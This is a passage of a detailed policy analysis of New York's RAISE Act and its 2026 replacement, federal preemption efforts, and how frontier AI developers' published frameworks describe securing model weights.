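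The gap was also narrower because the bill counted internal use as deployment. Its definition of "deploy" begins with "to use a frontier model" and then mentions making it available to others. A company whose staff used an unreleased model to write software would have deployed it. Bores said in the interview that the bill would cover most internal deployments, and he agreed that more of the risk was coming from them. thezvi read "deploy" as meaning external access only, which the text doesn't support.

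The wording may even have required a developer to have a safety protocol before using a model to develop its successor, though not before training or testing the model itself. The exception for evaluation extends to "other frontier models", while the exception for training and development mentions only "the frontier model". A developer would have argued that work on a successor is part of development, and a court might have agreed.

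### What legislators removed in June 2025

New York reprints a bill when its sponsors amend it, adding a letter to the number each time. The RAISE Act had three prints. Bores introduced the first in the Assembly on March 5, 2025. Print A appeared in the Assembly on May 16 and in the Senate on June 3, and print B appeared in both houses on June 9, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025) and its companion page, *S 6953* (2025). Both houses passed print B on June 12.

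The cybersecurity paragraph barely changed between prints. The first print referred to access to or misuse of "the frontier model", which later prints changed to "the frontier models". But print B removed most of the provisions that would have made the paragraph effective early in training or easy to check.

| Provision | First print | Print A | Print B, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol before a newcomer starts training | Yes, with a redacted copy published | Yes, with a redacted copy sent to the state | No |
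| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough detail for a third party to check compliance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials' access on request | Attorney General, unredacted | Attorney General and Homeland Security division, redacted only as federal law requires | Same as print A |
| When harm by another person counts against the developer | The developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same as first print | The developer was a substantial factor, and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable |

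The rule for newcomers applied to anyone who was not yet a large developer but would become one by completing a planned training run. Before training, such a company had to implement a protocol that included the part on cybersecurity but not the parts on testing, since it had no model to test. This was the closest New York came to SB 1047's duty to secure a model before training. No print of the bill contained a matching rule for established developers, perhaps because the sponsors expected their existing protocols to cover new models. By deleting the rule, legislators exempted the companies least likely to have mature security when training began.

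The New York State Senate's print A required an independent auditor to assess compliance with all of section 1421, using unredacted material. Because that section required a protocol that met the definition, the auditor would have had to consider whether the protections it described were reasonable, as well as whether the company had followed it. The auditor would also have examined the company's internal controls and listed any violations, and the company would have had to publish a redacted report. After the change, state officials were the only outsiders with a right to see the full protocol, and the act gave them no power to inspect a data centre.

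Print A also required a protocol to state its requirements specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. SB 1047 used the same words. Print B replaced this with a condition that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. The mention of third parties is puzzling, because the act placed no duties on them. A vague protocol could probably meet the new condition, so breaches of vague promises would have been as hard to prove as they are under SB 53.

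The text that Governor Hochul signed does not require an audit, though some law-firm summaries say it does. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also reported incorrectly that a qualified third party would need to review safety plans. The mistake is easy to make because the Senate's website has shown print A's text on its main page for the bill. Commenters on thezvi's post ran into the same problem, and one noticed that the site's link to the full text led to an older print.

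### Harm done by a thief

If someone steals a model's weights and uses them to build a weapon, the thief is the immediate cause of the harm. Under the act's first print and print A, the harm also counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Leaving a dangerous model's weights on a poorly protected server would easily meet that test.

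Print B set three conditions: that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and that different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

The last condition suits weight theft well because it covers security measures and distinguishes careless developers from unlucky ones. It would be met if a company had ignored a standard control that would have stopped the thief, but not if a foreign intelligence service had defeated every reasonable defence, in which case the harm would not count against the company.

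The second condition is much harder to meet. Any developer of a leading model can foresee that someone will try to steal it. A thief might succeed and then kill 100 people with a weapon, but few people would call that probable. People worry about catastrophic misuse because of its scale, even when it is unlikely. A test of probability could therefore excuse developers in the cases the act was meant to address.

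The change also affected the security standard, since the protections had to reduce the risk of access "leading to critical harm". If harm by a thief almost never qualified as critical harm, a protocol would hardly need to address theft. A court would probably have rejected this result, because it would leave the words "including by sophisticated actors" with almost no effect. The court could have avoided the problem by asking whether misuse was a probable consequence of leaving dangerous weights exposed, rather than of storing them at all.

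Print B also added a provision allowing a developer to argue in court that another person or entity is responsible for a harm or violation. After a theft of model weights, a company could have blamed the thief, or a supplier whose faulty software let the thief in. Legislators deleted a related rule from print A that would have voided contract terms requiring customers to take on liability under the act in exchange for access to a product.

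### Why the bill changed

Bores defended the audits in the May interview, weeks before they were dropped. He called them "really core to the bill" and compared them with the security audits that large AI companies already demand from their suppliers. He also described the text as the result of many compromises, and he had sent drafts to five or six major laboratories. According to thezvi, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote.

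MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Cost is a weak reason to drop audits for companies that spend over $100 million on training. The doubt about effectiveness is more serious, because the bill left auditors to follow unspecified "best practices" and companies would have chosen and paid their own auditors. As in California, that doubt is weakest for security, which auditors already know how to assess. Print B also removed whistleblower protections, and Bores explained that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

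MultiState does not explain why the rule on newcomers was dropped or why the treatment of intervening actors was narrowed. Dropping the newcomer rule is consistent with Bores's frequent argument that the bill would not affect any company until it had spent $100 million on training, since the rule applied to companies that only planned to spend that much.

These cuts left the security standard in place, but Hochul was still not satisfied with the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism is fair as applied to the cybersecurity paragraph, which named no control and no level of security. Legislators could have addressed it by adding guidance or a reference to an established standard, but the agreed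 amendments replaced the whole article. Under its own terms, the original act was to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the replacement on March 27.

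## How New York replaced its security standard in 2026

S8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed the security standard. The bill, formally the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole article that the RAISE Act had added to New York's General Business Law and replaces it. The new article requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework on ten subjects. Legislators copied the seventh, weight security, word for word from California's law, including the undefined word "unreleased".

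### What the repeal removed

| | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the security described | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | None |
| Attackers named | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Acts to prevent | Unauthorized access and misuse | Unauthorized modification or transfer |
| Weights covered | All frontier models under the developer's control, including some distilled models | Unreleased weights of frontier models |
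| Separate duty to safeguard | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | None |
| Deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Officials' right to the full document | On request, redacted only as federal law requires | None in the statute, though the state may create one by rule |
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |

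Under the new article, the Attorney General can argue that a developer's framework is incomplete, or that the developer broke it or made misleading statements about it, but not that the security it describes is too weak. A developer can now comply with the law by publishing and following a framework that doesn't address foreign intelligence services.

The amendment also dropped the rule on distilled models, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. A developer that distils a frontier model into a smaller one does not have to describe how it secures the smaller model's weights, unless that model itself passes the computing threshold.

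Developers will also have to report fewer thefts, because the amendment adopts California's rule that a theft of weights is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York's coverage improved in one respect. Unlike the original act's duties, the new framework duty can apply before deployment, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company with enough revenue therefore needs a framework while its first frontier model is still in training. But a start-up that spends $300 million on a model and has few customers now needs no framework, even after deployment.

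### Eight days in March

Section 3 of S8828 changes the original act's effective date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to January 1, 2027. Based on the signing dates that the law firm Davis Polk gives for the two acts, the original security standard had already been in force on paper for eight days, since March 19, when Hochul signed the replacement.

The new effective date applied immediately, but the repeal and the new article take effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that deployed a frontier model in New York during those eight days without an adequate protocol may technically have broken the law. A case is very unlikely, since the governor and legislative leaders had agreed months earlier to replace the text. New York has therefore had no weight-security duty in force since March 27 and will have none until January 1.

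### What the governor and the sponsors wanted

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes months of speculation about whether she would veto it. Her position was strong because New York's legislature has not overridden a veto since 2006. She signed on the condition that lawmakers pass the agreed amendments, and they had to weigh a weaker law against possibly none.

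She complained in her signing memorandum that the bill lacked specificity, and she also wanted New York to match California. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes her as saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

The amendment achieves most of that uniformity. Despite the complaint about specificity, the new article still doesn't name any particular protections, just as the original act required reasonable protections without naming any. Developers have more certainty only because they now choose the commitments that the state will hold them to.

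Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original act in the Senate, also introduced its replacement. The new findings replace the reference to reasonable protections with a call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". He and Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, appeared with Hochul in September 2026 when she announced the first full-time hire for the office that will administer the law. But Gounardes evidently did not consider disclosure enough, because seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendment he introduced S10456, a bill to restore a minimum standard.

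The legislature did get some provisions that California's law lacks. The most important for weight security are a requirement for detail and a state office that can write rules.

### A duty to describe security "in detail"

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. Lawyers have mostly overlooked the difference. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' frameworks identical, and Davis Polk attributes the requirement of detail to both laws.

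A court would have good reason to treat the difference in wording as deliberate. California's legislators deleted the words "in specific detail" from SB 53 before passing it. New York's legislators followed the final California text closely but added a requirement of detail. The word "handles" also suggests what a company does, while an "approach" can consist of general aims. A framework that only named the main types of security control would probably comply in California, but in New York the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to publish a "compliant document".

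Developers would reply that nobody intended a stricter duty, because the governor and legislators presented the amendment as alignment with California. That history helps them, but courts normally start from the text, and the developers' reading would give the words "in detail" no effect.

California lets a company keep its procedures for moving weights in an internal manual, but New York requires the detail in the framework itself. Developers may redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity, but the redacted procedures still bind them. A company that writes one framework for both states would probably write it to New York's standard, and California's Attorney General could then enforce the same details.

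New York's law, however, covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express territorial limit. If a company trains and tests a model entirely in Texas, New York's law does not apply to the model before launch. The law applies once the model is deployed in New York, but if "unreleased" means "not yet deployed", the weights item no longer covers it. On that reading, New York would never require the company to describe how it secures those weights. The requirement would probably apply if staff in a New York office used the model before launch, because the model would then be operating partly in the state.

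### The new office

The amendment moves oversight from the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has relevant experience from its 2017 cybersecurity regulation, which requires the companies it supervises to use measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication and to certify their compliance every year.

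The state has named the office DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its first full-time hire is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office had no full-time staff until September 2026, so it will have little more than three months with full-time staff to prepare for enforcement in January.

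By mid-November the office had opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by January 1. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. James's office had already publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. New York will depend heavily on such reports to learn when companies break their promises about weights, because no auditor will compare a company's framework with its conduct.

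Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. A developer could use one to shut down a model on its own servers, but not to stop a copy that a thief was running elsewhere. Neither Spangler nor EconoTimes mentions any proposed rule on weight security.

In November, Hochul also launched a New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, whose researchers will study whether AI systems are safe and secure, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The office could draw on that work if it decides to write security rules.

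### How far the office's rules could reach

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". California has given no agency comparable power. Davis Polk notes that New York's rules must go through notice and comment, so developers will see a draft and can object before it binds them.

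The office has the clearest authority to require developers to send in their frameworks, since the law names this explicitly. It could probably demand unredacted copies, because the article allows redactions when a developer "publishes documents", and sending a document confidentially to a regulator is not publication. Such a rule would restore much of the access officials lost in the repeal. It would also bring back the problem of keeping the frameworks secret, because the article exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests but does not exempt frameworks.

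The office could probably also specify what "in detail" means for weights. For example, a rule might require companies to state in their frameworks how many employees can copy unreleased weights, whether the machines holding them connect to the internet, and which classes of attacker the defences are meant to stop. Such a rule would implement an existing duty and let companies choose their own security measures. But it could affect what they choose, because few companies would want to tell the public that they had no plan for resisting foreign intelligence services.

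The office could also use registration to ask for a description of weight security. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", and it must update the statement after any material change. Developers would argue that the section concerns identity and ownership, since it lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. That list weakens the case for using the statement to collect security plans, though "all the information" is broad.

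A rule requiring developers to report every confirmed theft of weights is more debatable. Section 1429 permits additional reporting requirements, and early warning of a theft plainly serves safety. But the legislature chose to make a theft reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and an agency may not rewrite a definition because it prefers another. The office could reduce this problem by creating a separate, confidential report for thefts and leaving the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged.

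A comma in one of section 1429's examples could extend the office's reach further. The text refers to "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". If the comma is intentional, the office may be able to require companies to share their plans and protocols, which might include internal security manuals. If the drafters meant "information-sharing plans", the phrase covers only arrangements for passing on information after an incident. The second reading fits the grammar better, since "sharing plans" is an odd name for a document a company would submit.

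The office probably cannot require developers to have a particular level of security. Section 1429 authorises rules that implement the article, which requires companies to describe their security and follow the description. The additional requirements the section mentions concern reporting and publication. The law firm Alston & Bird described the department as responsible for "setting standards" for the safety of frontier models, which overstates what the section authorises.

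New York's courts have also limited agencies' power to make policy where the legislature has not. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor-smoking rules that a health agency had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a law. A security standard imposed under section 1429 could be challenged on similar grounds, and the challenge might be stronger because the legislature enacted such a standard in 2025 and then repealed it.

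### The bill to restore a minimum standard

S10456, which Gounardes introduced on May 15, 2026, would supply the missing authority. The bill would require the office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 that make large frontier developers' frameworks meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S10456*, 2026).

The bill does not mention weights, but the regulations could cover them. Frameworks cover weight security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. The office could therefore require every framework to include defences against insiders and criminal groups, or against state-backed attackers. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, they would then have to maintain those defences. New York law would again require developers to protect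 weights, as the original act did, though still only unreleased ones.

This arrangement would meet Hochul's objection to the original act better than the amendment did. With a regulation, developers can know in advance what the state expects, while under a "reasonable" standard they have to wait for a court to decide. The office would have to consider industry practice and national and international standards, and consult developers, academics, civil society groups and the Attorney General. It would also review the regulations every year, which would reduce the risk that companies keep paying for outdated controls. The law already charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering it, so taxpayers would not have to fund the expertise.

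The bill's main weakness is that its deadline falls 18 months after the RAISE Act takes effect, and a regulation adopted then might give companies further time to comply. The bill also lets the office decide nearly everything. The bill's phrase "unreasonable levels" of risk is no more precise than the original act's wording, and a cautious regulator could satisfy the bill with standards that every developer already meets.

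In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. If it does not pass by the end of December, when the 2025–2026 session ends, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul plans to make AI regulation a main subject of her next annual address to the legislature, but this does not necessarily mean she favours a minimum standard for security.

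The office could propose one, because from January 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature every year and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute or court ruling is known to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. The Trump administration has been trying to limit state regulation of AI for about a year. The president issued Executive Order 14365 about a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The order announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

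An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to find the law invalid or Congress to override it. Cooley advised developers after the March amendment that both laws remain in force until one of those happens. MultiState suggests that New York's law may be easier to defend in court now that it is limited to models with a connection to New York, presumably because states have less power to regulate conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. The White House's main policy argument, that companies face a "patchwork of conflicting state laws", is also weaker against two laws with nearly the same text. A company can meet both laws' weight-security requirements with one sufficiently detailed framework.

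The switch to disclosure may have created a different legal risk, because a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak. That objection does not apply to a rule requiring locked server rooms. The argument would be far from certain to succeed, since courts generally give states more room to require factual statements about a company's own products and practices.

Congress is the more serious threat to both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those "related to AI development". That category would very likely include a duty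 to describe how a developer secures weights before release. If the bill were enacted in 2027, the three-year override would last past the July 2028 deadline in S10456.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Neither state requires any audits. If the auditors examined weight security, the public would have more reason to trust companies' assurances than under either state law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, despite Trahan's support.

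Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. The draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the duty of care extended to the storage of weights, it would be closer to SB 1047's duty to protect than to the state disclosure duties it displaced. If the duty covered only the release of models, developers could lose their state obligations on weight security without gaining a federal one.

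## What developers have published about securing their weights

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 1, 2026. In these frameworks, developers mostly list familiar corporate security controls, such as encryption and staff screening, and say much less about which attackers those controls should stop. Most of these companies wrote about weight security before any law required it, so the law's main effect has been to make some of their statements enforceable.

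### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It called its plan the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in force voluntarily, and Anthropic said that policy may go beyond the law or differ from it.

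OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53, and its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, dates the SB 53 framework to May 28, 2026.

California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but not for breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy. A company therefore takes less legal risk by putting its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary document, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices, so the Attorney General might argue that both are binding. That argument would be weaker against Anthropic, which describes its policy as voluntary.

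In Europe, OpenAI's framework is the public summary of a fuller document. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. European officials should therefore see more about OpenAI's security than is in the text that California can enforce.

xAI published a framework dated December 30, 2025 and replaced it on June 30, 2026. The company became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

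Microsoft revised its safety framework in February 2026, and Google and Meta revised theirs in April. Meta's revision includes several provisions that resemble SB 53's, such as one on reporting the risks of internal use to authorities. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025, before legislators added any such duty to SB 53, and Zhu had found no later version by September 2026.

### What the texts say about weights

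OpenAI devotes about two pages to security. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. It screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data.

OpenAI's wording allows exceptions. Multi-party approval appears in a list of examples, so OpenAI does not promise it for every transfer. The limits on outgoing data apply "by default", which implies that staff can lift them. OpenAI also writes that it "may" log grants of access to model parameters, which does not commit it to doing so. The statement on encryption is firmer, and an unencrypted copy of unreleased weights would contradict it. OpenAI mostly describes its current practices instead of promising future ones,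 but under SB 53 such a description works as a commitment for as long as it stays in the text.

OpenAI cites four international standards and a SOC 2 Type II audit. The main standard, ISO 27001, covers information security management in any organisation, and the other three extend it to cloud services and personal data. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has chosen worked in practice over several months. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies which attackers the controls must withstand, so a company could meet both with much weaker security than level 4 on RAND's scale.

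xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) names more kinds of attacker. The company "will maintain a documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to stop, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored actors. The goal itself is in a separate document. Readers therefore know that state-sponsored attackers are on the list, but not how capable an attacker xAI expects to withstand.

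xAI bases its security on NIST Special Publication 800-171 and does not cite 800-172, the supplement on advanced persistent threats. Its listed controls are encryption of the weights, access based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfers. xAI mentions neither two-person approval nor limits on outgoing data. Neither xAI nor OpenAI mentions special hardware, such as chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs.

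Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties a model's security to the danger it poses before safeguards. For a "high" risk model, one whose deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" and protect the weights from tampering and exfiltration. A "critical" model could contribute to a catastrophe during development, or would pose a risk on deployment that safeguards could not sufficiently reduce. Meta will protect such a model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

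That qualification does not appear at the "high" level, so Meta promises less for its most dangerous models. Meta may be acknowledging that no company can stop every attacker. It also recognises that a critical model might need such tight limits on access that staff could not keep developing it. In that case, Meta would continue development only once safeguards had reduced the risk.

Meta mentions state and non-state actors as people who might misuse a model, but not as people who might steal its weights. It also promises to publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, with an overview of how it secures the weights against "external or internal threats". The public could learn more from those reports than from the framework.

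According to Anthropic's framework, the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The framework mentions penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and incident-response exercises. Anthropic's voluntary policy is more demanding. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires protection against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4. This recommendation does not commit Anthropic to that level, but thezvi argued that the company should be trying very hard to do at least what it asks of everyone.

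In 2025, Google DeepMind also used RAND's scale in its framework to recommend different security levels for models with different dangerous capabilities. A recommended level is more informative than a list of controls because it shows which attackers the company thinks developers should be able to stop.

| Question | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
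| Which attackers does it name? | Insiders | Non-state groups, insiders, state-sponsored actors | "External or internal threats" | Insiders, in the voluntary policy |
| Which standard or level does it cite? | ISO 27001 and three related standards; SOC 2 | NIST 800-171; SOC 2 | Its own risk levels | RAND level 4, as a recommendation to the industry in the voluntary policy |
| Which measures does it list? | Encryption, multi-party approval, logging, limits on outgoing data | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | "Heightened access controls" for high-risk and critical models | Penetration tests, independent reviews, incident exercises |
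| How does it address insiders? | Screening, training, monitoring | As part of the Security Goal | In reports on each model | The voluntary policy requires protection against them |
| Does it cover deployed models? | In general terms; the detailed list concerns "unreleased" weights | Yes, it refers to all "model weights" | Yes, depending on risk | Anthropic describes it as covering "model weights" |
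| How does it treat redactions? | Marks none | Marks none | Will explain redactions in model reports | The voluntary policy has rules for redacting risk reports |
| Does it describe or commit? | Mostly describes | Describes, and commits to keeping a Security Goal | Commits, depending on risk | Mostly describes |

OpenAI and xAI had little reason to redact anything, because their texts contain few details that would help an attacker. Neither company states how many people can copy its weights or how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. From January 2027, New York will require companies to describe "in detail" how they handle weight security. xAI's description would be hard to defend under that standard. OpenAI's is longer, but it describes types of control more than procedures.

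### The influence of the European code

The EU's Code of Practice seems to have shaped these texts at least as much as SB 53 did. The four headings in OpenAI's list of controls closely follow those in the code's security appendix, and "Security Goal" is the code's term. xAI's December text contained a statement of compliance with SB 53 and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The June text drops both passages and cites the EU code.

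This influence makes the frameworks broader than California requires. SB 53's item on weights doesn't cover intruders who use a model without copying it. The European code covers such access, and OpenAI says it limits this access to authorized staff, restricts the rate of use and monitors it. California's Attorney General could enforce those statements even though SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to make them.

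### What changed after SB 53

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, most written before 2026, and lists weight security as a common element. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Such laws are unlikely to change that practice much at first.

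xAI is an example. Zhu found only nine material changes between its August 2025 policy and the December text written for SB 53, and five of them were additions. The revision in June 2026 contained 44.

In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that the company's security was good enough to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The June text replaces that claim with the promise to maintain a Security Goal and the references to NIST 800-171 and SOC 2.

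The new text covers more attackers and names recognised standards, but it no longer claims that the defences are sufficient against any of those attackers. If a criminal gang had stolen the weights in spring 2026, that would have been strong evidence that xAI's earlier claim was wrong. A similar theft now would not contradict the framework, as long as xAI had a Security Goal and the listed controls.

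Zhu found no published explanation from xAI for any of the June changes. SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days if the changes were material. The law does not define "material", but withdrawing a claim about which attackers a company can stop is probably a material change. If it is, and Zhu did not miss a published justification, xAI has not met this requirement.

Before SB 53, Anthropic published a far more specific account of its defences than the passage on testing and review in its framework. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, described measures to protect weights from non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize access.

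The version of Anthropic's voluntary policy that applied until February 2026 also included a last resort. If the company could not adequately secure a model that needed stronger protection, even with interim measures, it would delete the weights and pause the training of comparably capable models until the required security was in place.

Anthropic removed both commitments when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It said it wanted commitments that one company could achieve alone in the current environment, while still setting out what the whole industry should do. It would now delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it had a clear lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that less careful rivals may overtake a company that stops alone. This argument is weaker for security than for a pause in training, because a rival's progress does not make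 a poorly guarded model safer to keep.

When Anthropic published its framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies cannot quietly abandon such commitments. The law protects only commitments in the framework. Anthropic removed its promise to delete weights less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not require it to justify the change because the promise was in its voluntary policy.

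Anthropic moved its expectations for security audits in the opposite direction, from the voluntary policy to the legal document. The old policy called for plans to audit the security programme. Anthropic expected these plans to include sample-based checks of whether controls worked and regular attacks by testers "who are industry-renowned". Zhu matched this passage to the framework's general statement about tests and independent reviews, which California can now enforce. The statement is much less specific, and a review by any competent outside firm would probably satisfy it.

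Anthropic's list of changes to the framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The entries concern risk thresholds and terminology, and none refers to the section on security. Readers cannot confirm that the section stayed the same, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts the framework.

Legal requirements appear to have lowered an existing standard at Microsoft. The company used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both require a yearly review but allow more frequent ones.

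### How often companies disclosed their changes

Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 such revisions by seven companies. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the company's own explanation told readers that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its strength or who had to act.

Companies had published explanations for eight of the revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. In the explanations, the companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of these changes. They mentioned some only in general terms, and they gave no indication of 30 percent of the 392 changes.

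The results for security were slightly better. Of 29 material changes to security commitments, companies failed to identify 55 percent clearly and gave no indication of 24 percent. xAI made five more security changes in revisions that it did not explain at all. The figures are imprecise because there were so few changes, and the study's 95 percent confidence interval for the 55 percent figure runs from 38 to 72 percent.

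Across all subjects, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies were less likely to identify those changes clearly than changes that strengthened a commitment. The people who write the explanations may just be more interested in what is new, so this does not prove that the companies meant to hide anything.

SB 53 has not visibly improved how clearly companies identify changes to their policies. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions they explained before January 2026, and 67 percent in the five they explained later. The later revisions come mostly from different companies, so the rise may not reflect any change in behaviour. The law requires a company to justify a material change, but the company can do that in a general statement without listing every commitment it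 altered. Zhu recommends requiring such a list. A version of the policy with every edit marked would meet this requirement, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven policy revisions, though not for the February 2026 rewrite.

Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu, who designed the study, settled the disagreements. No other person coded the texts independently, which is an important weakness. Because Anthropic is one of the companies studied, a check by human coders or another company's models would be especially valuable, and Zhu has published the data that would allow one.

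Other studies rate the frameworks more broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 risk-management criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI, which received a failing grade, down from fourth to seventh. Those rankings cover safety as a whole, so a company could rank well and still store its weights carelessly.

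### What the frameworks cannot show

All these studies assess what companies write, and a well-written document is weak evidence that a company's security is good. A company with excellent defences may publish few details to avoid helping attackers, and one with poor defences may hire a skilled consultant to write the document. OpenAI, for example, states that outside specialists test its controls, but its framework does not report whether the specialists got past them.

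Outsiders can sometimes detect a broken promise about a released model. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. The launch was public, so the group could compare it with the framework. But if OpenAI stopped requiring multi-party approval for access to its weights, nobody outside the company would see any difference.

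Readers cannot use Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework to work out how close an attacker could have come to the weights in the incidents of October 2026. Anthropic's framework describes regular tests and independent reviews, but Cathedral's agents entered the company's business systems. That does not show that Anthropic broke its framework, because regular tests can miss a weakness. OpenAI's framework describes staff screening and monitoring, but an engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI may also have done everything it described, because screening cannot identify every disloyal employee.

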